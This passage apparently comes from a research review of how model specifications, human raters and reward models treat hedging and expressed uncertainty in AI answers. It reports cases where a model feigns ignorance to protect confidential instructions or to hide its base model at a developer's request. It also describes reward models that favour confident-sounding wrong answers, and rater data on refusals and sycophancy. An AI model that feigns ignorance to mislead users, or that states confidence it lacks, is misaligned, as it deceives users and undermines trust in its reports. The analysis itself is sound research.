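| Why Acme wants to buy XYZ | Reported and possible reasons, with a note that neither company has confirmed them | Compliant |
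| | Reasons stated as fact | Violation |
| | Only "it's hard to say" and "just speculation" | Violation |

The grades depend on more than the five-step ranking. "No answer" is compliant for "gremlin", a minor issue after an honest attempt at the mathematics problem, and a violation when the model gives up at once. In the "gremlin" case, the model points the user to a tool that will certainly produce the answer, whereas a model that gives up at once offers nothing.

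Hedged wrong answers also get two different grades. Writing "I believe" before a wrong hash is a violation, but a wrong solution to the mathematics problem has only minor issues if it flags a doubtful assumption. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the user can see from the flagged assumption where the solution may have failed. The ranking puts "no answer" above "hedged wrong answer", but for the mathematics problem both have minor issues, so a rater who knew only these grades couldn't choose between them.

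In the longer compliant reply about the hash of "hello", the model writes "I recall", which resembles the "If I remember correctly" that OpenAI marks down. But it also explains that the hash is widespread on the web, so the user learns why the memory is probably reliable. Without such an explanation, "If I remember correctly" casts doubt on an answer that the model has good reason to trust. A rater or reward model that checked only for hedging words would treat the two replies alike.

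The wrong hash in the "gremlin" replies is the hash of "hello", so the same string is correct for one question and incorrect for another, and its appearance doesn't show which. To tell the two cases apart, a reward model trained on these comparisons would have to encode the hash of "hello", or at least the fact that nobody is likely to remember the hash of "gremlin". Otherwise, it might learn only that OpenAI's raters like plain answers to some questions about hashes.

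In one example, a user asks for a poem about a forest in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. The model writes a draft, says that it tried to meet the limit, and suggests double-checking. OpenAI grades this reply as compliant and the same reply without the warning as a violation, "given high uncertainty". The example omits the poem, so the grade can't depend on whether the syllable counts are right. OpenAI judges this hedge by how unsure the model was, as a norm based on calibration would, whereas in the "hello" example it judges the hedge beside an answer already known to be right.

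The acquisition question shows how to answer when no one outside the companies knows the truth. The compliant reply separates reported reasons from merely possible ones. Replying only with doubt is as much a violation as stating the reasons as fact. OpenAI classifies replying only with doubt as a violation of the chain of command, the part of the Spec about following instructions, and does the same for "This question is too hard for me". It therefore treats a model that uses doubt to avoid the work as failing to do what the user asked.

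### Doubt about the question

Uncertainty can also come from an unclear request, even when the model has the relevant information. In 2024, OpenAI instructed its model to ask a clarifying question in live conversation, "rather than guessing", if a request was markedly unclear. By October 2025, the default had moved toward answering. The model should normally attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too ambiguous.

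For example, when a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that there are other Rochesters. Asking which one the user means is a violation. But if a user asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team, unless it remembers that the user follows the San Francisco Giants. OpenAI doesn't give a threshold that separates these cases. When a developer asks for a translation of some code and wants only valid JavaScript in return, the model can't add an explanation outside the code, so it states its assumption about where the code will run in a comment.

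When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for, OpenAI says the model should explain that it can't read the label and ask for the name. OpenAI treats both "I can't answer that" and "It looks like ibuprofen" as violations, even though the second is hedged. With medicines, a light hedge does not excuse a guess when the user could easily provide the name.

### Hedges that don't measure the chance of error

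Other parts of the October 2025 edition tell the model to sound doubtful or certain for reasons unrelated to how likely its answer is to be right. In dangerous situations, the model should say that it lacks expertise and offer only generic advice. In one example, a user smells a strong gas leak in the kitchen, and the compliant reply says they "might consider leaving the area immediately" and reminds them that the model isn't a trained professional. Leaving is standard advice for a suspected gas leak, so this wording expresses more doubt than the chance of error warrants, and a frightened user might read it as optional. In the next example, a stranger won't leave the area outside the user's home at night, and the compliant reply lists steps the user "should take immediately", beginning with a call to emergency services.

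The first edition had a similar rule for legal, medical and financial questions. The model should inform the user without giving regulated advice, and any disclaimer should be concise, state that limit clearly and recommend a professional where appropriate. Like LAION's blanket warning, such a disclaimer can't help a reader tell a correct answer from a wrong one, because it describes the model's role, which is the same in both cases. Mowshowitz's list from February 2025 puts this rule at the developer level, so a company building a medical application could explicitly lift it.

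OpenAI requires its model to express uncertainty on one subject, its own consciousness. The model should say that the question is open to debate, whatever probability it internally assigns to either answer, and answering "yes" or "no" is a violation. OpenAI describes this default as a practical choice that it believes reflects the scientific consensus.

OpenAI wants the model to present its views on questions of opinion as subjective instead of expressing uncertainty. If there is no real moral disagreement, the model should answer without "false neutrality or excessive qualifications". When asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should reply "Yes, of course they should!", and calling the question complex is a violation. OpenAI also forbids comforting users with false certainty. If a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, "I'm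 sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" is a violation because the model can't know that.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec treats false premises more gently than the instructions for InstructGPT's raters did. Those raters were to favor outputs that refuted the idea that Hillary Clinton went to jail. In an example in the Spec, a user assumes that the Earth is flat. The compliant reply acknowledges that some people believe this and cites the scientific consensus that the Earth is roughly a sphere. OpenAI rejects a stiffer reply in which the model apologizes, declines to "endorse" the claim and calls it a misconception. Both replies correct the user but differ in tone. A reward model trained on such a pair could still learn to favor replies that attribute well-established facts to scientists over replies that simply state them, because attribution also distinguishes the preferred reply.

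### When "I'm not sure" is not a report of ignorance

Under the October 2025 edition, a model should answer as though it lacked the information when it can't give a straightforward answer without breaking a higher-level rule, such as those on confidential information or hazardous knowledge. OpenAI gives a separate ranking of responses for these cases, from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission (withholding information that would change the user's understanding), a lie of commission (an intentionally false statement) and revealing confidential information.

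A refusal ranks above a lie, but it can reveal confidential information. In OpenAI's example, a confidential instruction bans the word "delve". When the user asks whether the instructions include that word, the model should refuse, which reveals nothing because it would refuse whether or not they did. The user then tries a phrase from the instruction, "Never use the word". If the model refuses only when the phrase is correct, the refusal confirms it, and a user could reconstruct the whole instruction by guessing phrase after phrase. The model should therefore reply that the phrase could come from many places. If the user insists on a yes-or-no answer about whether it has seen the phrase recently, it should answer "NO", which OpenAI labels a lie of commission but grades as compliant.

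OpenAI applies the same reasoning to a user who, hoping to confirm a recipe for a weapon, lists steps for combining three chemicals and asks whether the model knows of any application. The compliant reply begins "I'm not aware of any such applications". This would look the same as an honest admission of ignorance to both the user and a researcher who counts abstentions.

The model may lie to protect a message only if someone has explicitly marked it as confidential. If a developer bans the word "delve" without mentioning secrecy, the model should admit the ban when asked. OpenAI adds that these exceptions are extremely unlikely to arise in normal use and usually involve someone trying to trick the model.

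In OpenAI's specification, "Do not lie" is a user-level rule, so a developer can override it with an explicit instruction. In one example, a company wants to hide that its bot, Fred, is built on GPT-4, so it tells the model to say it doesn't know or to deflect. If a user asks whether GPT-4 powers the bot, as any curious customer might, the compliant reply begins "I'm not sure". OpenAI notes that using a model to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it leaves enforcement to those policies and has the model comply.

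Such replies are probably too rare to change what "I don't know" generally means in ChatGPT's answers, but they make the training signal less consistent. A model learns to write "I'm not sure" both when it lacks the answer, as in the "gremlin" example, and when it has the answer, as in the Fred example.

### The editions of 2026

OpenAI updated its model guidance on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, removed outdated guidance for models that don't reason before answering, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes also list a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".

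The edition of October 29, 2026 was a larger revision, in which OpenAI arranged the Spec around five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the other four are care, human agency, minimizing harm, and honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. A value can guide a model there, though it is less specific than a ranking of outcomes or a graded reply about a hash.

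OpenAI also adjusted some default behaviors and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The note lists no change to the ranking of outcomes or the rule on percentages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Guidelines are still weak defaults that context can override.

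His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several principles would support, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. The older examples about uncertainty mostly avoid this problem. For example, a rater couldn't work out from a general wish to be honest or helpful that "If I remember correctly" is a minor issue before a hash the model knows well.

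Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new edition.

### Claude's constitution and other specifications

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains the character and values it hopes Claude will have, whereas Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Spec as a set of principles and rules of action. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about how confident it is. It treats needless caveats as excessive caution and wants Claude to avoid deliberate vagueness, noting that a model can decline to answer without being vague.

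Both companies therefore reject hedging as a safe default. The needless caveats that Anthropic discourages in Claude are much the same fault as the "excessive qualifications" that OpenAI discourages, and the empty reply about Acme's plans would do badly under either document. Both companies also want a model to admit what it doesn't know.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how to judge a hedge. Under Anthropic's standard, stated confidence should match actual confidence, so hedging a right answer isn't a fault if the model really was unsure. OpenAI ranks a hedged right answer below a confident one, and the uncertainty section in the 2025 edition of its specification doesn't mention calibration. OpenAI also gives more weight to consequences, because its rule for expressing uncertainty depends on whether doing so would influence the user's behavior. Strict calibration would call for similar wording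 in answers about a film and about medicines if the model is 90% sure of both.

OpenAI's text is easier for a rater to apply because its graded replies show where a hedge helps, where it does no good and where it hides a lack of effort. Anthropic's constitution has no comparable graded answers to factual questions, and a rater can't tell from one answer whether Claude's confidence was accurate. Anthropic's expanded 2022 instructions to raters were closer to OpenAI's examples. They ranked a rough estimate of the flight price, with an explanation of its limits, above a bare admission of ignorance, much as OpenAI prefers qualified reasons for the Acme purchase to a non-answer.

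The two specifications differ most on feigned ignorance. Anthropic lets Claude withhold information, including confidential instructions, but says it should basically never lie, and counts white lies as lies. OpenAI also forbids white lies by default, but makes exceptions for protected information and for a developer's explicit instructions. Under Anthropic's rule, the question about the three chemicals would seem to call for an open refusal, even if refusing might reveal something to the user. In return, users could believe Claude's "I don't know" if it followed the rule.

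Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) find in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish model specifications, with little independent guidance on how to write them. Constantin notes that Microsoft issued its own in September 2026.

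## Whether human raters prefer hedged or decisive answers

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to admit doubt when it matters, but a model trained on raters' choices learns to do this only if raters reward it. The available studies suggest that raters clearly penalize answers that refuse or dodge a question. They dislike hedged answers much less, and the evidence that they like bold claims is mixed. Most of these studies look for patterns in existing preference data, which records raters' choices but not their reasons. One experiment instead changed the tone of the answers and recorded how raters responded.

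### A small gap in the preference data

Zhou and colleagues examined the four datasets behind a reward model from OpenAssistant: OpenAI's comparisons of answers by a model that searches the web, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (HH-RLHF), and a dataset labeled "synthetic". The texts that raters chose contained slightly fewer strengtheners, or expressions of certainty, than the texts they rejected. The researchers had expected more, because language models are often overconfident.

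| Texts containing | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so a text picked at random has a 50% chance of being the chosen one. Raters chose 47% of the texts with a hedge and 48% of the texts with a strengthener. Both differences from 50% are statistically significant but small.

In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not toward certainty. However, raters also preferred plain texts to strengthened ones by 9%, so part of the pattern could be a mild dislike of any comment on confidence. Only the comparison between hedged and strengthened texts points to a dislike of doubt in particular.

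Even a small preference can matter in training if the reward model applies it to every hedge. The same researchers compared three GPT-3 models from different stages of training. The base and fine-tuned models used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model did the reverse. This is consistent with a penalty on hedges, although OpenAI may not have trained these models on the same four datasets.

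The counts have other weaknesses. The researchers took their lists of 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners from models' answers to multiple-choice questions, and they warn that the lists may need adapting for other kinds of text. A phrase like "I'm not sure" in a summary may report the original poster's doubts. The choices in the synthetic dataset may not have been made by humans. The datasets also date from the early 2020s, when models wrote much weaker answers than they do now.

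### Whether the hedged answers were worse

Raters might also reject hedged answers because those answers are wrong more often. In the tests by Sadi and colleagues described earlier, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. If a rater compares one answer of each kind, and the two are right or wrong independently, only the unhedged answer is right in 38% of pairs (0.640 × 0.598) and only the hedged answer is right in 14% (0.360 × 0.402).

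Now suppose the rater notices which answer is right in a quarter of those cases and otherwise picks at random. The hedged answer then wins 47% of the time, which matches the share of hedged texts chosen in the data from Zhou and colleagues, even though this imaginary rater has no preference about tone. The match is partly luck, because the error rates come from other models and questions, but it shows that differences in accuracy could easily produce a gap of this size.

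A better analysis would compare answers that are equally accurate. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) comes closer to this. Its main subject is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but it covers tone as well. The researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or more authoritative. They then estimated how much each feature mattered when the others were equal:

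P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Here φ is +1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if response B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. The formula has the same form as the one for reward models but replaces the difference in scores with a sum of visible features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about the same share as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

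No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' choices, though authoritativeness predicted them better in some checks. More truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen, other things being equal. An authoritative tone therefore seems to matter to raters even after allowing for truthfulness, but GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness labels and could have missed errors. GPT-4's instructions also described authoritative responses as "confident, commanding, or forceful" and possibly lacking nuance. Authoritativeness in this sense isn't simply the opposite of hedging, since a plain answer like "It's Nouakchott" is unhedged but hardly forceful.

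Averages can also hide whether a preference is reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reexamined sycophancy in three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Similarly, the penalty on hedging might come mostly from cases where the doubt was unnecessary. To find out, researchers would have to judge whether each hedge was warranted, but preference data don't record how likely the model was to be right.

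### Differences between datasets

How raters respond to expressed uncertainty depends on what they are judging. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched for recurring differences between paired responses without choosing in advance which differences to look for. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a complex signal into a few recognizable features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

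The table gives some of the results. Each change is the difference, in percentage points, between how often a response wins when it has the feature and how often it wins when its rival has it. For example, a change of −14 could mean that a response wins 43% of the time when it has the feature and 57% of the time when its rival does.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
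|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
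| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

The first row combines uncertainty with deflection, so it is weaker evidence against expressing doubt than it looks. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different software for representing the text, the matching feature was deflecting a question "by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge" instead of giving a substantive answer. A response such as "I think it's Nouakchott" does answer the question, so it may not count as deflection. Anthropic's expanded instructions to raters also ranked a bare admission of ignorance below a hedged estimate, so some of the penalty may reflect those instructions.

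In PRISM, where participants often discussed contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, they were less likely to prefer responses that were too definite or that refused to take any position. Movva and colleagues interpret this to mean that participants preferred responses that engaged with the question in a balanced way. On Reddit, by contrast, definitive answers were preferred. The Reddit data record upvotes on comments, so they show what forum readers liked, not how paid raters applied a guideline.

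One participant in Community Alignment preferred a qualified answer about language requirements for jobs. It said that a strong B1 or B2 level (intermediate) is enough for most positions, but that senior or research roles may need C1 (advanced). The participant liked this distinction and called another response "too strict". The qualification gave information that a job applicant could use, whereas a general warning that requirements vary would have added little.

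The large penalty for refusals on LMArena, a site where users vote on anonymous models, is weaker evidence about how users judge admissions of ignorance than it seems. The refusals that most strongly matched the refusal feature were replies to requests for sexual or otherwise harmful content, and users preferred the models that complied.

This study can't show how raters treat hedges on factual answers. The researchers removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as those about mathematics and code, because correctness might dominate raters' choices and the study's method was unlikely to detect it. On HH-RLHF, the features also captured only about 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

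Movva and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, but point out that a model can learn from a feature that merely accompanies good answers. They warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF might learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of learning to give a helpful answer where possible. Developers therefore have reason to care that raters reject hedged answers more often, even if raters don't object to the hedging itself. AI judges don't necessarily share this pattern. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in VLFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4V, preferred answers had 1.48 times as many hedges as rejected ones of similar length.

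### An experiment with tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers by giving five language models hidden instructions before asking them to summarize news, describe products or explain how to do something. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it didn't know the topic. Another told it to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well. Two more varied how complex the language was.

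The experiment covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, a second group checked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the language was. None of the crowdworkers saw the hidden instructions. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error.

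| Hidden instruction | Flagged by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Of the three kinds of answer, the crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious ones and the fewest in the authoritative ones, when the reverse was true. For authoritative answers, they reported less than a tenth of the error rate that the researchers found. They also underreported how often these answers misrepresented information in the request, putting it at 2.6% when the researchers found 19.3%.

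The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. But the researchers' own figures are uncertain. They checked 300 answers for each type of error, or about 60 for each of the five versions if they divided the sample evenly. The factual error rates are therefore based on roughly 7 to 15 errors per version. The researchers also knew what they were testing and describe their labels as "not strictly an unbiased set". The difference for authoritative answers is too large for these problems to explain easily, but the exact gap between 20.3% and 24.6% means little.

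Authoritative answers scored slightly higher overall than answers written without a tone instruction, and cautious answers scored lowest. Ratings for assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the experiment, but this alone can't show whether an assertive tone raises scores or whether raters perceive good answers as more assertive.

The lower scores for caution may not reflect a prejudice against it, because the instruction changed what the models said as well as how they said it. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, Cohere's Command 52B model, under the cautious instruction, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. It then suggested trying a recipe website or asking a knowledgeable friend. Without the instruction, it gave a recipe, which a rater who wanted to make sloe gin would have good reason to prefer.

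The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results and report that including them didn't significantly change the conclusions. But the sloe gin reply shows that an answer can be unhelpful without being an outright refusal. The experiment shows that an authoritative manner makes errors harder for raters to notice, but it didn't measure how much a rater would deduct for adding "I think" to an otherwise identical answer.

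The researchers also compared models trained in different ways. Crowdworkers rated Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, as more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Command 52B, which Cohere fine-tuned on preference scores by a different method, was the least assertive for its quality. Hosking and colleagues call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF may increase assertiveness more than quality, because the models also differed in other ways. The comparison also shows that a model can score well without sounding especially assertive.

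### Why raters might mark down doubt

Many raters don't check the facts, even when they are allowed to. The crowdworkers who looked for errors were told to use Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker had less than three minutes to read a request and two answers and check both for seven kinds of error. Such a short time makes it tempting to trust an answer that sounds confident instead of looking up the facts.

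Factual errors are also harder to spot than refusals. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with each other more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). A separate group gave the same outputs overall scores. Refusals lowered these scores more than any other kind of error, and much more than factual errors did. If raters treat "I don't know" like a refusal, a model could score higher by inventing an answer than by admitting ignorance.

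Raters can often recognize the truth even when they can't look it up. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* describes an experiment in which crowdworkers without internet access compared two responses to each of 266 common misconceptions, one that corrected the user and one that agreed convincingly. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The test was demanding because a preference model had selected the most appealing agreeing response from 4,096 candidates for each misconception. Both responses could sound confident, so the study shows the limits of raters' knowledge rather than the effect of hedging.

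Raters may also take confidence as a sign of competence. Hosking and colleagues connect their results to research on speech, which has found that a speaker's accent and style affect how trustworthy or intelligent they seem. One study they cite found that people considered non-native speakers less credible. In their own work, crowdworkers' general impressions of an answer affected their judgments of its accuracy. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The instructions said to judge relevance and factual accuracy separately, but crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these answers.

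People can lose trust in a confident adviser once they discover its errors, but raters rarely get that feedback. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, players learned after each round whether they had been right to rely on an AI's answer. After seeing five confident errors, players averaged 86% in later rounds, compared with 98% for players who had seen five correct answers that were needlessly hedged. A rater who compares two answers and moves on faces no consequences from an overconfident answer unless someone checks the work.

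Expressing doubt sometimes makes an answer less useful. Someone who asks for a recipe gains little from being told that the model may not know it, and a needless hedge makes readers check things they could have relied on. Raters who mark down these replies are doing their job properly. The three explanations call for different changes: giving raters more time and evidence for checking, training them not to judge facts by tone, or improving the hedges in the answers. Existing preference data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

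### Do raters penalize honesty?

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) treats raters' preference for decisive answers as settled, citing earlier work for the claim that they "penalize responses that admit uncertainty". He argues that RLHF therefore teaches models to be fluent and courteous about things they don't know. For example, a model without access to delivery records might tell a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days. DeVilling compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

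The claim is partly right, but it groups together refusals, admissions of uncertainty and very short answers. Raters clearly penalize refusals of reasonable requests. In HH-RLHF, they also penalize responses that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly, by 14 points. The evidence that raters penalize hedging in responses that do answer the question is much weaker. The difference in the data from Zhou and colleagues is 9%, so raters still chose the hedged text in nearly half of the comparisons, and much of that difference could be because the hedged answers were less accurate.

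Raters do reward truth, but weakly when errors take effort to find. Truthful responses had an advantage in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, and factual errors lowered overall scores in the work by Hosking and colleagues. These results contradict DeVilling, who also writes that in training "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing pushes a model toward true answers. Raters could do better in his package example, because they can see without any research that the model has no delivery records. Anthropic called a similar invented flight price "terrible" in its instructions.

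InstructGPT's over-hedging is also evidence that raters don't always mark down answers that express doubt. Its developers suspected, but didn't test, that the model over-hedged because raters were instructed to reward humility. If they were right, a written guideline can outweigh any dislike of hedging that raters already have.

None of these rater studies changed only a guideline's clause on uncertainty. The closest evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues, who compared two groups of crowdworkers. One group checked answers against a list of errors before giving an overall score, and the other gave only an overall score. In almost every case, the first group's scores were more closely related to the errors than the second group's. The researchers concluded that asking people to look for particular faults influences their overall judgment. But the first group supplied both the error labels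 and the scores, so a worker who disliked an answer could have marked it down on both. The list also had no entry for overconfidence or over-hedging.

A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show raters pairs of answers that differ only in a hedge, and give half the raters a guideline with an added sentence asking them to reward warranted doubt. If raters chose the hedged version 45.5% of the time without the sentence and 50% of the time with it, about 1,900 comparisons in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Somewhat more comparisons would be needed if each rater judged many pairs. At the £0.30 per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid for overall scores, raters' pay for 3,800 comparisons would be less than £1,200. Running the test separately on right and wrong answers would double the cost, but would show whether the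 added sentence makes raters favor hedges only on wrong answers or on all answers.

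## What reward models and AI judges reward

In the preference data that Zhou and colleagues examined, human raters chose plain answers only slightly more often than hedged ones. RLHF with a reward model trained on such choices can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency to answer without hedging.

### From a slight preference to a strong one

If raters choose the plain version of an answer 54.5% of the time and the hedged version 45.5%, the usual formula for reward models scores the plain version higher by ln(54.5 / 45.5), or about 0.18 points. A reward model that can't separate warranted hedges from unwarranted ones applies this penalty to every hedge.

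The effect on the language model depends on how hard the developer trains it against the score. Developers commonly add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If training runs all the way to the optimum, then

new odds of plain to hedged = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.18 multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by about six, so a model that used to hedge half its answers would hedge about 14% of them. With β at 0.05, it would hedge under 3%. Real training stops short of the optimum and responds to many other features, but a model could still come to hedge much less when raters prefer the unhedged answer only slightly more than half the time.

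Zhou and colleagues published an early test of this effect in 2024. They gave OpenAssistant's open reward model questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no city named, so the scores could reflect only the wording. Plain openings averaged 4.03, those expressing certainty 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

At face value, the score gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would win 99.7% of comparisons. That figure is probably too high, because reward models are trained on complete replies and their scores for fragments may be unreliable. Later tests of the same model on complete answers found a much weaker preference.

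### Confidence scores on identical answers

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues used complete replies from RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies in which one is better than the other. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10 and changed the replies only by attaching a random high score (7 to 10) or low score (0 to 3) to the end of each.

The tested reward models consistently favored the copy of a reply with the higher confidence score, whether that reply was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better reply had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse reply much more often than they did without the scores. "Confidence: 9" is no longer than "Confidence: 2", so a preference for short replies can't explain the result.

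According to Leng and colleagues, preference datasets generally contain few requests for a confidence score and few replies that give one. The reward models therefore had little chance to learn when a high score is appropriate. They may reward high scores because they learned from other replies to reward confident wording.

The researchers tried two repairs. One fine-tunes an existing reward model on copies of the same reply, so that high confidence raises the score of a reply that raters chose and lowers the score of one they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

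r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the reply without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a reply that scores one point above the average and subtracts 0.8 points from a reply that scores one point below it.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary RLHF and 0.046 after RLHF with the adjusted scores. Its accuracy (76.4% and 77.0%) and AUROC (0.58) were about the same. The model's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy with the adjusted scores, but that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than after ordinary RLHF.

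Neither repair requires anyone to supply correct answers, so both are easy to apply. But they treat a reply as good if raters or the reward model favored it. If raters chose a well-written but false reply, the first repair would teach the reward model to favor high confidence in that reply.

### Hedged answers in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They argue that an unbiased reward model, if it is capable of the task, should score answers in this order:

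plain right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

This matches the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, apart from the option of not answering. In both, the value of a hedge depends on whether the answer is right.

The plain answers began "The answer is", and the hedged ones began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The questions came from four collections: MMLU (academic subjects), GSM8K (grade-school math), PlausibleQA (questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of tasks). The table's middle column gives the range across the four collections, and the last column gives the average loss.

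| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer scored above plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, from OpenAssistant | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

All five models generally scored a plain wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. The only exception among the twenty combinations of model and collection was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time.

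Accuracy here means how often the reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one. It fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the right answer contained a hedge and the wrong one didn't. On the math questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored the hedged right answer higher only 26.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

DeBERTa, the model that Zhou and colleagues had probed, lost the least accuracy. It was close to chance on many of these questions even without hedges, so it had less accuracy to lose, and its smaller drop doesn't make it a better guide to uncertainty. The four newer models judge answers much better overall, but they penalize hedges more consistently.

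Length may explain part of the penalty. The hedge lengthens the answer from four words to eleven, and in a separate test on math problems, the four newer models also gave lower scores to correct answers that were needlessly long. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high confidence even when both replies were equally long.

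### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues also repaired the reward models without retraining them. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, and computes the score from it. Their method removes the part of the activation that marks a hedge:

1. Run the reward model on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and record the activation at the end of each.
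2. Average the hedged activations, average the plain ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scale the result to length 1 to get a direction, p.
3. For each new answer with activation h, measure how far h extends along p and subtract that part: h′ = h − (p·h)p.
4. Compute the score from h′ instead of h.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let p be (0.6, 0.8), and suppose a plain answer has the activation (2, 1) and adding a hedge moves it to (2.9, 2.2), a shift of 1.5 times p. Step 3 turns both activations into (0.8, −0.6), so the two answers get the same score.

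A hedge's effect on the activations varies from question to question. The method removes only the average effect, so differences between questions remain. It is useful only if those differences reflect something relevant, such as the reward model's estimate of whether the answer is correct.

To check this, the researchers separated the questions a reward model ranked correctly without hedges from those it got wrong. They then compared the plain and hedged versions of the right answer. The table shows how often Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version on MMLU.

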